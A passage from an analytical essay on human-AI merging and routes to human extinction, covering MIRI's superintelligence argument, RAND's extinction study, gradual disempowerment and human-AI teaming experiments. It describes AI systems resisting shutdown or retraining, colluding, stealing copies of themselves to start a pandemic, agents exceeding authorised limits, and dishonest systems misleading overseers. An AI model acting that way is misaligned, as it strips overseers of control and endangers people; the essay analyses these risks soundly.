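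In December 2025, researchers at the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan presented some of the smallest programmable robots so far. Each runs on light and can sense temperature, follow simple instructions and swim. It measures about 200 by 300 by 50 micrometres and has roughly 30,000 times the volume of a red blood cell. At that size, it would block the brain's small blood vessels.

A team led by Deblina Sarkar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has come closer to what Kurzweil described. In a 2025 study, the researchers attached cell-sized electronic devices to immune cells and injected them into the blood of mice. The immune cells carried the devices to an inflamed part of the brain, where infrared light from outside the skull powered the devices to stimulate nearby neurons. So electronics can reach the brain without surgery, but these devices went only where there was inflammation,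 and they could not read neurons or exchange data with a computer. Kurzweil's timetable leaves at most thirteen years to develop them into a safe, two-way connection in large numbers of people.

### Whole brain emulation

Emulating a brain requires a map of its neurons and connections and a model of how they behave. In 1986 biologists published an almost complete wiring map of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Forty years later nobody has a model that reproduces everything the worm does. The map shows which neurons connect, but not how strong each connection is, how it changes with experience, or what the chemicals around the neurons do.

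Brain mapping has advanced much faster than brain modelling. In 2024 the international FlyWire project published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a simple model in which each neuron adds up its inputs and fires when they pass a threshold. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted many of the neurons that make a real fly feed. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems linked a model of this kind to a simulated fly body, which walked and groomed itself. Separate software handled much of the leg movement, so the simulation was further from an uploaded fly than the videos suggested.

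A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. In 2024, researchers at Harvard and Google mapped one cubic millimetre of human brain tissue, and the images took up 1,400 terabytes. A whole brain is around 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so imaging it at the same resolution would produce about 1.7 billion terabytes. Storage will get cheaper and AI already does much of the tracing, but researchers would still have to image the tissue and work out how to turn the map into a working mind.

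The present method also requires a dead brain, because the brain must be cut into slices thousands of times thinner than a millimetre for the microscopes. Such an emulation would add nothing to a living person, and people disagree about whether the resulting model would be the person whose brain was copied.

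## How the change could end in human extinction

Whether merging with machines could end humanity depends partly on what counts as human. People could also die out without merging with machines. A superintelligence, a new weapon or a self-copying technology might wipe them out, or machines might gradually take over the work and resources that people depend on.

Any of these disasters could also stop short of extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three outcomes:

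- **Extinction:** no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains.
- **Irreversible collapse:** some people may survive, but they can never restore a viable civilisation.
- **Permanent disempowerment:** people survive, perhaps in comfort, but have no realistic way to regain control.

People live in so many places and conditions that any account of human extinction has to explain why nobody would survive anywhere. Public debate tends to blur the difference between extinction and collapse. When people in the AI industry estimate the chance of "doom", some mean extinction and others include collapse, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

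### A superintelligence with aims of its own

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, made the best-known case that a superintelligence would kill everyone in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI's *The Problem* sets out much the same argument more briefly. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Somebody builds a superintelligence.
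2. The superintelligence pursues goals persistently, because a system that gave up easily could not do long and difficult tasks.
3. Its goals differ from the ones its developers intended.
4. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference, so people are in the way.
5. The superintelligence is able to defeat them.
6. Everyone dies, either because it removes them as rivals or as a side effect of what it builds.

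Yudkowsky and Soares use the word "want" to describe how a system behaves, whether or not it feels anything. They say the chess program Stockfish wants to win because it defends its pieces, lays traps and changes its plans when an opponent blocks them. They think training an AI system to succeed at hard tasks amounts to training it to want things.

They expect AI systems to end up with the wrong goals because developers do not write those goals directly. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can tell from the numbers what its goals are. Their main analogy is evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but gave them a taste for sweet and fatty food. That taste served its purpose until people invented foods such as ice cream. An AI system trained to be helpful might likewise acquire a goal that leads it to act helpfully during training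 but not later.

The argument applies even to a system that isn't hostile to people. A system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off or retrained, since either would make the goal harder to reach. People could also threaten one superintelligence by building another. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if such a system doesn't care about us and uses the world's resources for its own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

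MIRI illustrates how one-sided a conflict would be by imagining, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times as fast as people. In one week they would do about 190 years of thinking. MIRI accepts that their technology would not advance at that rate, because experiments take time. But it expects them to need fewer experiments and to favour very small machines or engineered microbes, which work faster than anything on a human scale.

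MIRI also thinks that self-copying machinery could make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months through its waste products and heat. A rough calculation shows how much growth this would take. People use about 20 terawatts of power, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 from the Sun. After nine doublings, human energy use would exceed 10,000 terawatts. If that energy came from a source such as nuclear fusion, the waste heat would probably warm the planet by more than ten degrees, though the oceans would delay most of the warming by years unless the growth continued. Nine doublings in four months means one about every two weeks. Bacteria double much faster than that, but no industry has come close to that rate.

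The weakest step is the claim that developers will fail to give a superintelligence acceptable goals. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, points out that AI companies, unlike evolution, have engineers who can pause the process, test the results and make changes. The companies also need products that customers can use and regulators will allow. AI systems that are not yet dangerous could help with alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system clever enough to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people could not tell whether its solution was correct.

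Much of the disagreement is about whether experience with weaker systems will apply to stronger ones. MIRI compares testing an AI system to judging whether someone would abuse power by watching them play a board game. The player knows you are watching and has no real power to abuse. Similarly, a system that cannot take over is in a different situation from one that can, and developers may get only one attempt with the latter. Kraus objects that Yudkowsky and Soares do not explain clearly why they expect such a sharp difference between the two.

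Some system must be the first to have a real chance of taking over. But if abilities grow gradually, earlier systems will be able to do smaller amounts of harm, and some with bad goals will probably do it. Developers could learn from those failures, as long as they slow down enough to do so and the more capable systems don't wait until they can take over.

In 2026, AI agents from more than one company acted beyond what people had authorised. These incidents support the claim that present training does not reliably keep agents within limits, which is an early step in the argument that AI could cause human extinction. They provide very little evidence about extinction itself, because they do not show that the agents had lasting aims of their own or could have survived a determined effort to stop them.

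Kraus also doubts that a misaligned superintelligence would necessarily win. Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story in which an AI system called Sable steals a copy of itself, gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. Better security at the AI company or the laboratories could interrupt this plan, and cheaper AI systems could monitor Sable's messages. Kraus also finds it implausible that nobody in the story suspects AI is behind the pandemic. By the time a superintelligence exists, there may be billions of other capable AI agents, some on the side of humans. Yudkowsky and Soares think these agents would be more likely to collude. MIRI adds that a superintelligence could prepare many attempts at once and would need only one to work.

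Even a successful AI takeover might leave people alive but permanently disempowered. In the online discussion *But why would the AI kill us?*, one commenter guessed that killing everyone would increase the resources an AI system could get by only a trillionth to a billionth, and that keeping the Earth livable would delay its plans by perhaps a month. If these guesses are about right, a superintelligence would need to care about people only very slightly to spare them. The commenter still thought a takeover had about an even chance of causing billions of deaths.

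In *Resources for Chapter 5*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI is unlikely to care about people even slightly. They may be too confident, since AI systems learn so much from human writing. But a slight concern for humanity would not protect most individuals. A superintelligence could preserve the species by keeping a few thousand people alive, and AI systems at war with each other might not do even that.

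### Weapons and replicators that could reach everyone

Joy feared that knowledge alone would one day let a small group cause mass destruction. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, has a similar worry about superintelligence. He thinks the basic danger is that it would give people more power and make dangerous technologies easier to build, whether or not the AI itself gets out of control. Doubting that an AI would go rogue is therefore not enough reason to dismiss the risk. For this to cause extinction, someone would have to want a weapon of mass destruction, AI would have to help them make it, and the weapon would have to spread faster than defences and kill even the last isolated survivors.

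In 2025 researchers at RAND, an American think tank known for its work on nuclear strategy, studied whether AI could kill everyone. The team, made up of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They examined whether AI could cause extinction using nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the atmosphere, but not whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, and The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's main conclusions.

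| Means | RAND's finding | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way to cause extinction | About 12,000 warheads are too few to hit everyone or contaminate all farmland, and they would raise less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs |
| Engineered pathogens | Could not say whether extinction was likely, but could not rule it out | Isolated communities would survive unless something else reached them |
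| Powerful greenhouse gases | A true extinction threat, though AI's role is unclear | Someone would have to make a few hundred million tonnes without anyone stopping them |

Pathogens are the hardest of these to judge. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 survivors, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Vermeer writes that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it infected. Reaching everyone would be harder, because to leave fewer than about 4,000 survivors, a disease would have to kill all but one person in two million, including people on remote islands and in communities that had cut themselves off.

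Ordinary climate change would leave some habitable places, if only near the poles. The gases RAND considered trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. The necessary amount, a few hundred million tonnes, is less than the mass of plastic the world produces each year, so industry could make that much, but hiding it would be very hard. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues used measurements of the air to show that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas that damages the ozone layer, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year. The amount needed here is more than ten thousand times as large. An attacker could stockpile the gas and release it all at once, but would still need factories and storage on an enormous scale.

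RAND concluded that an AI system would need all four of the following to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

The last requirement is a serious obstacle for present systems. A pandemic that killed most technicians would shut down the power stations and data centres that AI depends on long before everyone had died. Robots could remove this obstacle. In a separate paper on robotics, RAND warns that there may one day be millions of robots that hostile AI could take over with a software update.

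A human attacker would not need to survive, but would need a very unusual motive, since the attacker's own side would die too. Groups with such motives do exist. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and apocalyptic beliefs. It released anthrax in Tokyo in 1993, but used a harmless strain. Better advice from an AI system might have prevented that mistake, and Nielsen worries about this sort of help. Even so, a successful anthrax attack would not have come close to threatening human extinction.

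RAND's findings are good evidence that extinction is much harder to cause than a catastrophe, but weaker evidence that extinction could happen only on purpose, because the team studied just three means of causing it. In MIRI's scenario, by contrast, expanding machinery would heat the planet without any human or machine aiming to kill people.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a research and campaigning group, made a different criticism in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argued that an invader does not need to kill a population to control it. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 of its nine million people, or roughly 0.01 per cent. An AI system that gained control in this way could then cause extinction by any method and over any length of time.

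The Dutch example supports the case for disempowerment better than the case for extinction. The occupiers had many uses for a living Dutch population, and the occupation lasted only five years because other countries were still fighting. But the example shows that an AI system may not have to kill everyone in one campaign to cause extinction. RAND itself noted that attacks could be combined, and that survivors of a collapse would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

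Joy worried most about technology that copies itself. One gram of something that doubled every day would weigh a billion tonnes after 50 days if it never ran short of materials or energy. Brown and Duguid replied that every replicator depends on its environment, where it meets predators and shortages.

Mirror bacteria might escape some of these limits. The molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things use mainly one form of each. In December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Science* that bacteria built from the opposite forms might evade immune systems and the viruses and other organisms that keep ordinary bacteria in check. They feared fatal infections in people and in a large share of plant and animal species. Nobody can make such bacteria yet, and the scientists, who thought it would take at least a decade, recommended that nobody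 try. Mirror bacteria might still not kill everyone, because they would be unable to use many ordinary nutrients and some people might survive in sealed shelters.

### What happened to the working horse

Machines that never attack anyone could still leave people with no way to make a living. The usual precedent is the horse. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from a peak of about 26 million during the First World War to about 3 million in 1960. For most of the nineteenth century, new machines had increased the demand for horses, because railways brought more goods to the station and horses had to haul them the rest of the way. Tractors and lorries then took over the hauling.

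In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that people would lose their place as the most important factor of production, just as horses had lost theirs to tractors. He said that smaller rations of oats could have delayed the tractor but not stopped it. More than forty years later his prediction looks premature, since the number of Americans on payrolls outside farming has risen from about 90 million to nearly 160 million. But horse numbers also rose for decades after the first railways, so this growth doesn't show what would happen if machines could do nearly everything.

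Some economists take comfort from comparative advantage, a principle that David Ricardo set out in 1817. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything, because each can concentrate on the work where it gives up the least other output. If an AI system is a thousand times better than a person at research but only ten times better at gardening, the two may produce more in total when the person does the gardening and the AI system does more research.

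The principle compares what each side gets from trade with what it could produce alone. It does not guarantee that either amount is enough to live on. If a machine costs c to run for an hour and does what a person would need n hours to do, no employer who can get another machine at that price will pay the person an hourly wage above

w = c / n

If the machine costs $2 an hour and does 40 hours of human work in that time, an employer would pay a person at most 5 cents an hour, or 50 cents for a ten-hour day. That is a real gain for someone who could produce goods worth only 3 cents an hour working alone, but they still starve if food and shelter cost $2 a day. The economic historian Gregory Clark made the same point about horses. There was always some wage at which they could have stayed in work, but it no longer paid for their feed.

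The economics writer Noah Smith has given the best answer to this calculation, which is that the cost of running a machine includes what it could have earned elsewhere. If chips or energy are scarce and the machine could do extremely valuable research, c might be thousands of dollars an hour, and human wages could be high. But this holds only while machines are scarce, and if machines are short of energy and land, they compete for them with people, who need both to live. Around 1915, about a quarter of American cropland was used to feed horses and mules, and once farmers owned tractors, they had better uses for that land.

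MIRI adds that comparative advantage assumes both sides will trade. A superintelligence that could take what people have might gain more by taking it than by trading for it.

The argument from horses is weakest where it moves from losing work to dying. *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, a 2015 essay by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, stressed that people, unlike horses, can own capital, share in the income from it, and vote to redistribute income. A small share might be enough to live on. World output in the mid-2020s was worth about $115 trillion a year. If machines multiplied that by ten, 1 per cent of the total would give every person about $1,400 a year. At present prices that is nearly $4 a day, a very poor living but above the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day.

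Extinction would therefore require everyone to lose their claim to even a small part of a much richer economy. Some people are closer to losing it than others. According to the *World Inequality Report 2022*, the poorer half of the world's population owns about 2 per cent of its wealth, and a voter in Malawi has no say in how the United States or China taxes AI companies. Mass starvation in countries without AI companies is easier to imagine than the death of everyone, including the people who own shares in those companies.

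Horses did not die out. Their numbers fell largely because owners stopped breeding them, and the United States had roughly 7 million again by the late 2010s, mostly for riding and sport. They survived because people like them, but humanity could not count on machines to feel the same way about humans.

### Gradual disempowerment

Property and votes protect people only while institutions respect both. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture spreads through people who choose what to read and repeat. A government that ignores its citizens too much risks strikes, unpaid taxes and soldiers who refuse to fire.

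AI could weaken these pressures even if no system tried to seize power. A firm that replaces its staff with cheaper AI does better than its rivals, so the others follow. A government can then raise most of its revenue from AI companies and use machines to police its population. These changes also reinforce one another. Companies that no longer need workers can spend their wealth on changing the law, and AI systems that write most of what people read can influence what voters ask for. Each company or official may be acting sensibly in handing over a little more control at each step, even though hardly anyone would have chosen the result.

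Countries that depend on oil revenue give a rough idea of how this might go. The governments of Kuwait and Qatar rely much less on taxing their citizens than most governments do, and their citizens have limited political power but live comfortably. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. So a state can stop needing its people's taxes without starving them, and strong institutions may survive the change. But every oil state still needs human soldiers and officials, and AI could end that dependence too.

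Disempowerment could turn into extinction if the machine economy no longer depended on people and competed with them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues cite a related account in which machines take over industries one by one until they can sustain an economy without humans, and humanity then dies. Extinction is much less certain than the loss of influence, because people would notice hunger long before they noticed a gradual shift in who controls the law, and many would resist while they still could.

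A decline through fewer births, like that of the horses, would be slower still. If women had one child each on average, each generation would be about half the size of the one before. The population would take about 21 generations, or more than 600 years, to fall from eight billion to four thousand. People would have centuries to change their minds, if they still controlled the conditions in which they raise children.

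*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) reasonably objects that Kulveit and colleagues, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh in a similar account, assume uninterrupted technological progress. Making advanced chips takes specialised factories, reliable power and trade among many countries, all of which depend on working institutions. If AI damaged those institutions badly enough, the supply of chips might fail before machines could run the economy alone. The result could be a severe collapse, but people would still be needed to rebuild.

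## Whether merging would keep people in control

Some people who expect machines to surpass humans think the best protection is to merge with them. Sam Altman argued for this in his 2017 essay *The Merge*. He wrote that two species will come into conflict if both want to dominate the planet and only one can, so people and AI should become one team whose members care about each other. He thought a merge was "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, he thought, people might turn out to be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to a larger one.

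In Altman's loose use of the word, a merge could mean putting electrodes in the brain or everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot. Neither would guarantee that people and machines had the same goals, and humans have fought each other despite belonging to one species. His language has since become milder. The Nation (2026) contrasts the essay with a May 2026 message in which he said OpenAI wanted to build tools that "augment and elevate people" and did not want to replace them.

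Elon Musk's version relies on the speed of communication. In 2016 he told a conference that people would need a digital layer in their brains to avoid becoming house cats to AI (South China Morning Post, 2016). The following year, in an interview for Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, he argued that people type so slowly with two thumbs that a fast AI system would gain little by consulting them and would go its own way. The more separate it was, he said, the more likely it would be to turn on them.

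Musk expected that, with a fast enough link, the AI would feel like part of the user. Someone who needs food says "I'm hungry" without mentioning the limbic system, the part of the brain involved in hunger and fear. In the same way, someone whose AI solved a problem would say "I've got it". Musk hoped that billions of people would have such a link and make decisions about the future together.

Kurzweil sees less of a threat. In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, he writes that AI is "not an alien invasion" because it evolves from within us, and he compares it to the stick an early human used to reach a higher branch. But the fact that people made AI does not settle who will control it, since people also write computer worms and often cannot stop them once they spread.

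Vinge called this approach intelligence amplification. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he argued that it would probably be easier than building a superhuman machine from scratch, since humans already embody solutions to the hardest problems. He guessed that even in 1993 a person with a PhD and a good workstation could get top marks on any written intelligence test. At best, he thought, humans would become their own successors, and knowing where they came from would soften any injustice they did. But he ended the essay unsure whether this approach was any safer.

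### The argument in steps

The four men do not set out their reasoning in the same way, but a common argument would run as follows:

1. AI systems will become far more capable than people are on their own.
2. People who stay separate from these systems will lose control of the future.
3. A close link between people and AI will be ready before that happens.
4. The human part of a merged system will contribute enough for it to compete with AI systems that have no human part.
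5. The human part will decide what the merged system tries to do.
6. Enough people will have the link, on terms that leave them in charge of it.
7. Merging will therefore keep people in control.

People can stay in control without merging if AI never becomes that capable. If it does, the case for merging depends on when the link between people and machines becomes available, what people contribute to the combined system, whether they direct the machines or the machines direct them, and who owns the equipment.

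### Whether the link would come in time

Musk told Wait But Why that people should avoid developing superintelligence too far ahead of a merged brain-computer interface. Kurzweil's timetable includes roughly the gap Musk wants to avoid. AI passes human level by 2029 and, according to the cover of Kurzweil's 2024 book, becomes superintelligent during the 2030s, but nanorobots do not connect brains to the cloud until late in that decade. For several years, AI systems would be ahead of people who had no way to connect to them. Kurzweil writes that "we will enhance our cognition quickly enough to adapt", but he does not explain in the book's introduction how people would manage until the link was ready.

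Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, compared a sudden advance in AI to an express train, which nobody can hitch a lift on by standing in front of it with a thumb out. Wood's *Future Technology* gives Tallinn's reasons for thinking the advance could be sudden. One was that a new algorithm might arrive without warning, as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem did in 1993, and another was that computers would by then be far faster than human-level intelligence required. The second reason looks weaker now, because AI laboratories are short of chips and use nearly all they can get.

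Predictions about the link between brains and computers have been too optimistic. In 2017 Musk expected people without disabilities to be able to use one in eight to ten years, or by 2027 at the latest. According to *Wiring the Brain for AI*, he also hoped to put implants in paralysed people by the end of 2020, but that took about three years longer. Facebook said in 2017 that within two years it would have a cap that could send 100 words a minute from the brain, according to MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don’t Believe It*, but it abandoned the plan in 2021. In late 2026 implants are still in trials for people with severe paralysis, so if superintelligence comes in the next decade, the link is very unlikely to arrive first.

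Even a link that arrived in time might help only for a while. Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, assumes that AI's ability grows exponentially:

A(t) = A(0) × e^(kt)

Here t is time and k is the growth rate. The computer at the other end of a brain link can also grow without limit. But Kitamura assumes that a decision is authentically a person's own only if the crucial steps happen in the brain, which can process only a limited amount of information. This limits what a merged person can achieve while still making the decisions.

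Suppose the ceiling is m times the ability of an ordinary person. The time between AI overtaking ordinary people and AI reaching the ceiling is then

T = ln(m) / k

If AI starts at ordinary human ability and doubles in ability every year, merging that raises people's ability at most tenfold would keep them ahead for a little over three years. A thousandfold limit would keep them ahead for about ten years, and each further doubling of the limit would add only one year.

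Ability is not really a single number, and Kitamura assumes the limit on consent without testing it. But the model helps explain why a much better interface might give people surprisingly little extra time. Kitamura proposes raising the ceiling by adding brain tissue grown from stem cells. Nobody has shown that this would make a person more intelligent, and Kitamura accepts that large additions might change who the person is.

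### What happened to chess teams

A merged person could keep up with AI in one sense, because their AI half could be as good as any other AI. It is less clear whether the human half would improve on it. Chess has the longest record of people and computers working together on a task that computers came to do better.

Vinge suggested in 1993 that some chess tournaments should admit teams of people and computers. Garry Kasparov tried the idea in 1998, a year after he lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue computer. He played Veselin Topalov in a match where each could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid games the month before, but this match ended 3–3. The computers caught tactical mistakes, which removed much of Kasparov's advantage.

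In 2005 a website held a "freestyle" chess tournament that allowed any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers. They finished ahead of Hydra, one of the strongest chess machines of the time, and of grandmasters who had their own computers. The amateurs were much weaker players than the grandmasters, but they were better at getting the programs to examine the right positions.

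People could help chess programs because the programs still had weaknesses that a person could spot, but these became rarer as the programs improved. In 2017 a program playing without human help won a freestyle tournament that was also open to teams of people and programs. In correspondence chess, where players may use computers and have days to choose a move, nearly all games at the highest level now end in draws, and a person's help seldom changes the result.

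People remained useful in chess for some years after computers had overtaken them, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to merge with machines. But chess programs improved gradually, and people would have less time to contribute if AI improved faster. Chess is also a closed game with fixed rules. In politics or medicine, people may have information that the machine cannot get, and they have to decide what counts as success.

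Human chess still thrives, mainly because tournaments ban computer help and people enjoy watching other people play. Companies and armies have no such rule. If a system without people in it works better, they will be under pressure to use it unless the law requires human involvement.

### Experiments with people and AI

Laboratory studies cover a wider range of tasks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The table gives the average differences in Hedges' g, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between two groups' averages. A positive number means the combination did better.

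| Comparison | Average difference | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Same, in tasks of choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Same, in tasks of creating something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Same, where people alone beat AI alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
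| Same, where AI alone beat people alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People usually did better with AI's help, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The result for creative tasks, such as writing or making images, is uncertain because it rests on only 34 measurements, but combinations did significantly better on those tasks than on decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often requires human insight but also includes routine filling-in that AI can do well.

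The last two rows matter most for merging. One group of researchers used the same set-up for different tasks. AI alone was 73 per cent accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55 per cent accurate, and the two together were 69 per cent accurate. AI alone was also 73 per cent accurate at identifying birds, but people alone were 81 per cent accurate and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the machine.

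A little algebra shows how demanding this becomes as AI improves. Let p be the share of cases the AI gets right, c the share of its mistakes that a person corrects, and s the share of its right answers that the person spoils. Adding the person changes the accuracy by

c(1 − p) − sp

The person helps only if c/s is greater than p/(1 − p). If the AI is right 73 per cent of the time, the person has to be more than about 2.7 times as likely to correct a mistake as to spoil a right answer. If the AI is right 99 per cent of the time, the person has to be more than 99 times as likely, which someone much less able than the AI will rarely manage.

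These experiments may understate what combinations can do. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice, and only three experiments divided the work in advance so that each side did the parts it was better at. The AI systems were also old by 2026 standards, and the researchers left out tasks that neither people nor AI could do alone.

Two later trials with doctors and GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, gave different results. In a trial published in 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. The median score was 76 per cent for doctors who could use the model and 74 per cent for those with only their usual resources, while the model alone scored 92 per cent. In a 2025 trial, 92 doctors decided how to manage a patient's care. Those using the model did better than those without it and about as well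 as the model alone. Doctors using the model did not clearly outperform the model alone in either trial, though in a hospital they would also have to examine the patient and gather the information that the written cases provided.

In the hotel reviews, the problem was that people misjudged when the machine was right, not that there was a delay. An implant would remove some of the delay in combining a person with AI, but it would not by itself improve the person's judgement.

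### Who steers whom

Musk's comparison with the limbic system is a good argument that a less intelligent part can direct a more intelligent one. The cortex does most of a person's planning, yet much of that planning serves hunger, fear and affection. Perhaps a superintelligent layer could serve human wishes in the same way. But the cortex evolved with the limbic system and dies with it, whereas an AI system could run on other computers without its user. Its developers would also have trained it separately, for their own purposes.

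A two-way link would also give the machine a way to influence the person. The N1 implant only reads brain activity, but the merging that Musk and Kurzweil describe also requires sending information into the brain. Wait But Why points out that a hacker could use such a link to change someone's vote or desires without the person knowing. The AI's maker might do the same in smaller ways that its terms of service allow.

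This sort of influence does not need an implant. Altman wrote in 2017 that "our phones control us", and admitted that he found it very hard to resist doing what the algorithms steered him towards. He offered this as evidence that the merge had begun, but it is also evidence against the idea that merging keeps people in control.

MIT Technology Review compared Musk's plan to having Google's suggested searches appear inside the user's head. The experiment closest to his plan is a 2023 study in which Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant that suggested text favouring one side. Those people argued for that side more often, and their own opinions moved towards it afterwards. Many did not notice that the assistant was biased.

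Those participants could at least see which words came from the machine. Musk wants an AI that no longer feels like something "other", but users who cannot tell its suggestions from their own thoughts cannot easily check them. It was reasonable for Otto to trust his notebook without checking it, because he had written every entry himself. A merged person would extend the same trust to a system that somebody else could update.

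Vinge recognized that people could feel in control when they weren't. In his most hopeful scenario, people who declined enhancement might be given "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". A merged person could be similarly mistaken and sincerely report being in charge.

### Who would have the link, and who would own it

Musk presents merging as a way to spread power. He told Axios that he wanted a "democratization of intelligence", so that governments and large corporations would not monopolize it. If many people had superhuman abilities, they could keep each other in check. But merging would also spread the power to do harm, which worried Joy.

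Kurzweil expects access to be cheap. In a talk reproduced in *Ray Kurzweil*, he called technology a leveller, since anyone can now use the smartest systems for a small subscription. He also expects people to be willing to merge. In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he recalls that twenty years earlier people did not think they would carry phones either. But implants, unlike phones, require surgery, and giving them to a billion people over ten years would take 100 million operations a year, about a third as many as surgeons now perform worldwide. Reaching the billions Musk hopes for would take much longer, unless someone develops a link that needs no surgery.

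The first healthy users of brain implants would probably be rich or well connected. Olson (2026), in *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price*, reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on superintelligence, wants to delay having children until technology like Neuralink's can augment their intelligence. If merging gave a real advantage, those who had it early could use it to stay ahead, leaving control with a minority of people.

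A user might own the implant but would normally subscribe to the AI, which runs on a company's computers and changes when the company decides. Some AI companies or their owners already have stakes in brain-interface companies too. Musk controls both Neuralink and the company that makes Grok, and OpenAI has invested in Merge Labs. A user who disagreed with such a company about how the AI should behave would have little bargaining power, especially after coming to depend on the AI for thinking.

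People with medical implants already depend on the companies that make them. The American company Second Sight made a retinal implant that gave some blind people limited vision. It ran into financial trouble and stopped supporting the device around 2020, when more than 350 people had one. If an implant failed after that, its user could not count on getting it repaired. Laws could give users stronger rights. In 2021 Chile amended its constitution to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it, but a right to privacy does not ensure that a company will keep running the servers an implant may depend on.

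Whole brain emulation would bring the same problem in its most extreme form. An emulated person could in principle run as fast as the hardware allowed, so the human part would no longer slow the system down. But whoever owned the computer could pause, copy or alter that person.

### When merging would help

Altman's answer to many of these worries is that "the merge happens slowly" (June 2025, quoted in TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*). Small steps give people a chance to notice harm and turn back, as deaf communities had time to argue about cochlear implants. But Altman also noted in 2017 that gradual processes are hard to notice. Gradual disempowerment would happen in small steps too, so a slow merge is safer only if people can still withdraw from it.

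A better answer is that people could keep the slower decisions, such as which goals to pursue and when to stop, and leave the fast work to machines. They would not have to keep up with every thought an AI system has. Suppose a task has 10,000 equal steps and a machine does each one 10,000 times as fast as a person. If people do one step in a hundred, the task goes only about 100 times as fast as it would without the machine. If they do only one step in 10,000, it goes about 5,000 times as fast, half the speed of a machine working alone.

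Human oversight can therefore take little work if people review only a few important decisions. They would still need to understand what they were approving, and a dishonest system could frame the choice to make their answer almost certain. Independent AI systems might help by checking its account. People can do all of this through a screen, though, and someone who thinks about a decision for a week gains almost nothing from an implant that transmits the answer a few seconds sooner.

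A slower takeoff would give companies time to develop better brain-computer links and regulators time to test them. The estimates for 2026 suggest that AI research was probably not yet accelerating by itself, so a slower takeoff remains possible. But people could also use the extra time for alignment research or better laws, which would protect everyone, including those who never want an implant.

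Merging is most likely to help while AI systems still have weaknesses that people can recognise, as chess programs did in 2005. Users would also need to be able to inspect the AI's suggestions and disconnect without losing their livelihood, and competitors would have to accept limits on systems that run without people. Under those conditions, merging could make people more capable and perhaps give them a few more years of useful influence. It offers much less protection against a superintelligence with aims of its own, the danger that led Musk to propose it. A person linked to such a system would still depend on somebody having given it acceptable goals.

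## Whether a merged humanity would still count as humanity

Suppose somebody gives AI systems acceptable goals, and merging goes as well as Kurzweil hopes. A century from now, nobody has an unaided biological brain, and everybody is happy about it. Kurzweil would say humanity had flourished, while Joy might well say it had ended. They would disagree about what extinction means and which kinds of it are bad.

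### Kinds of extinction

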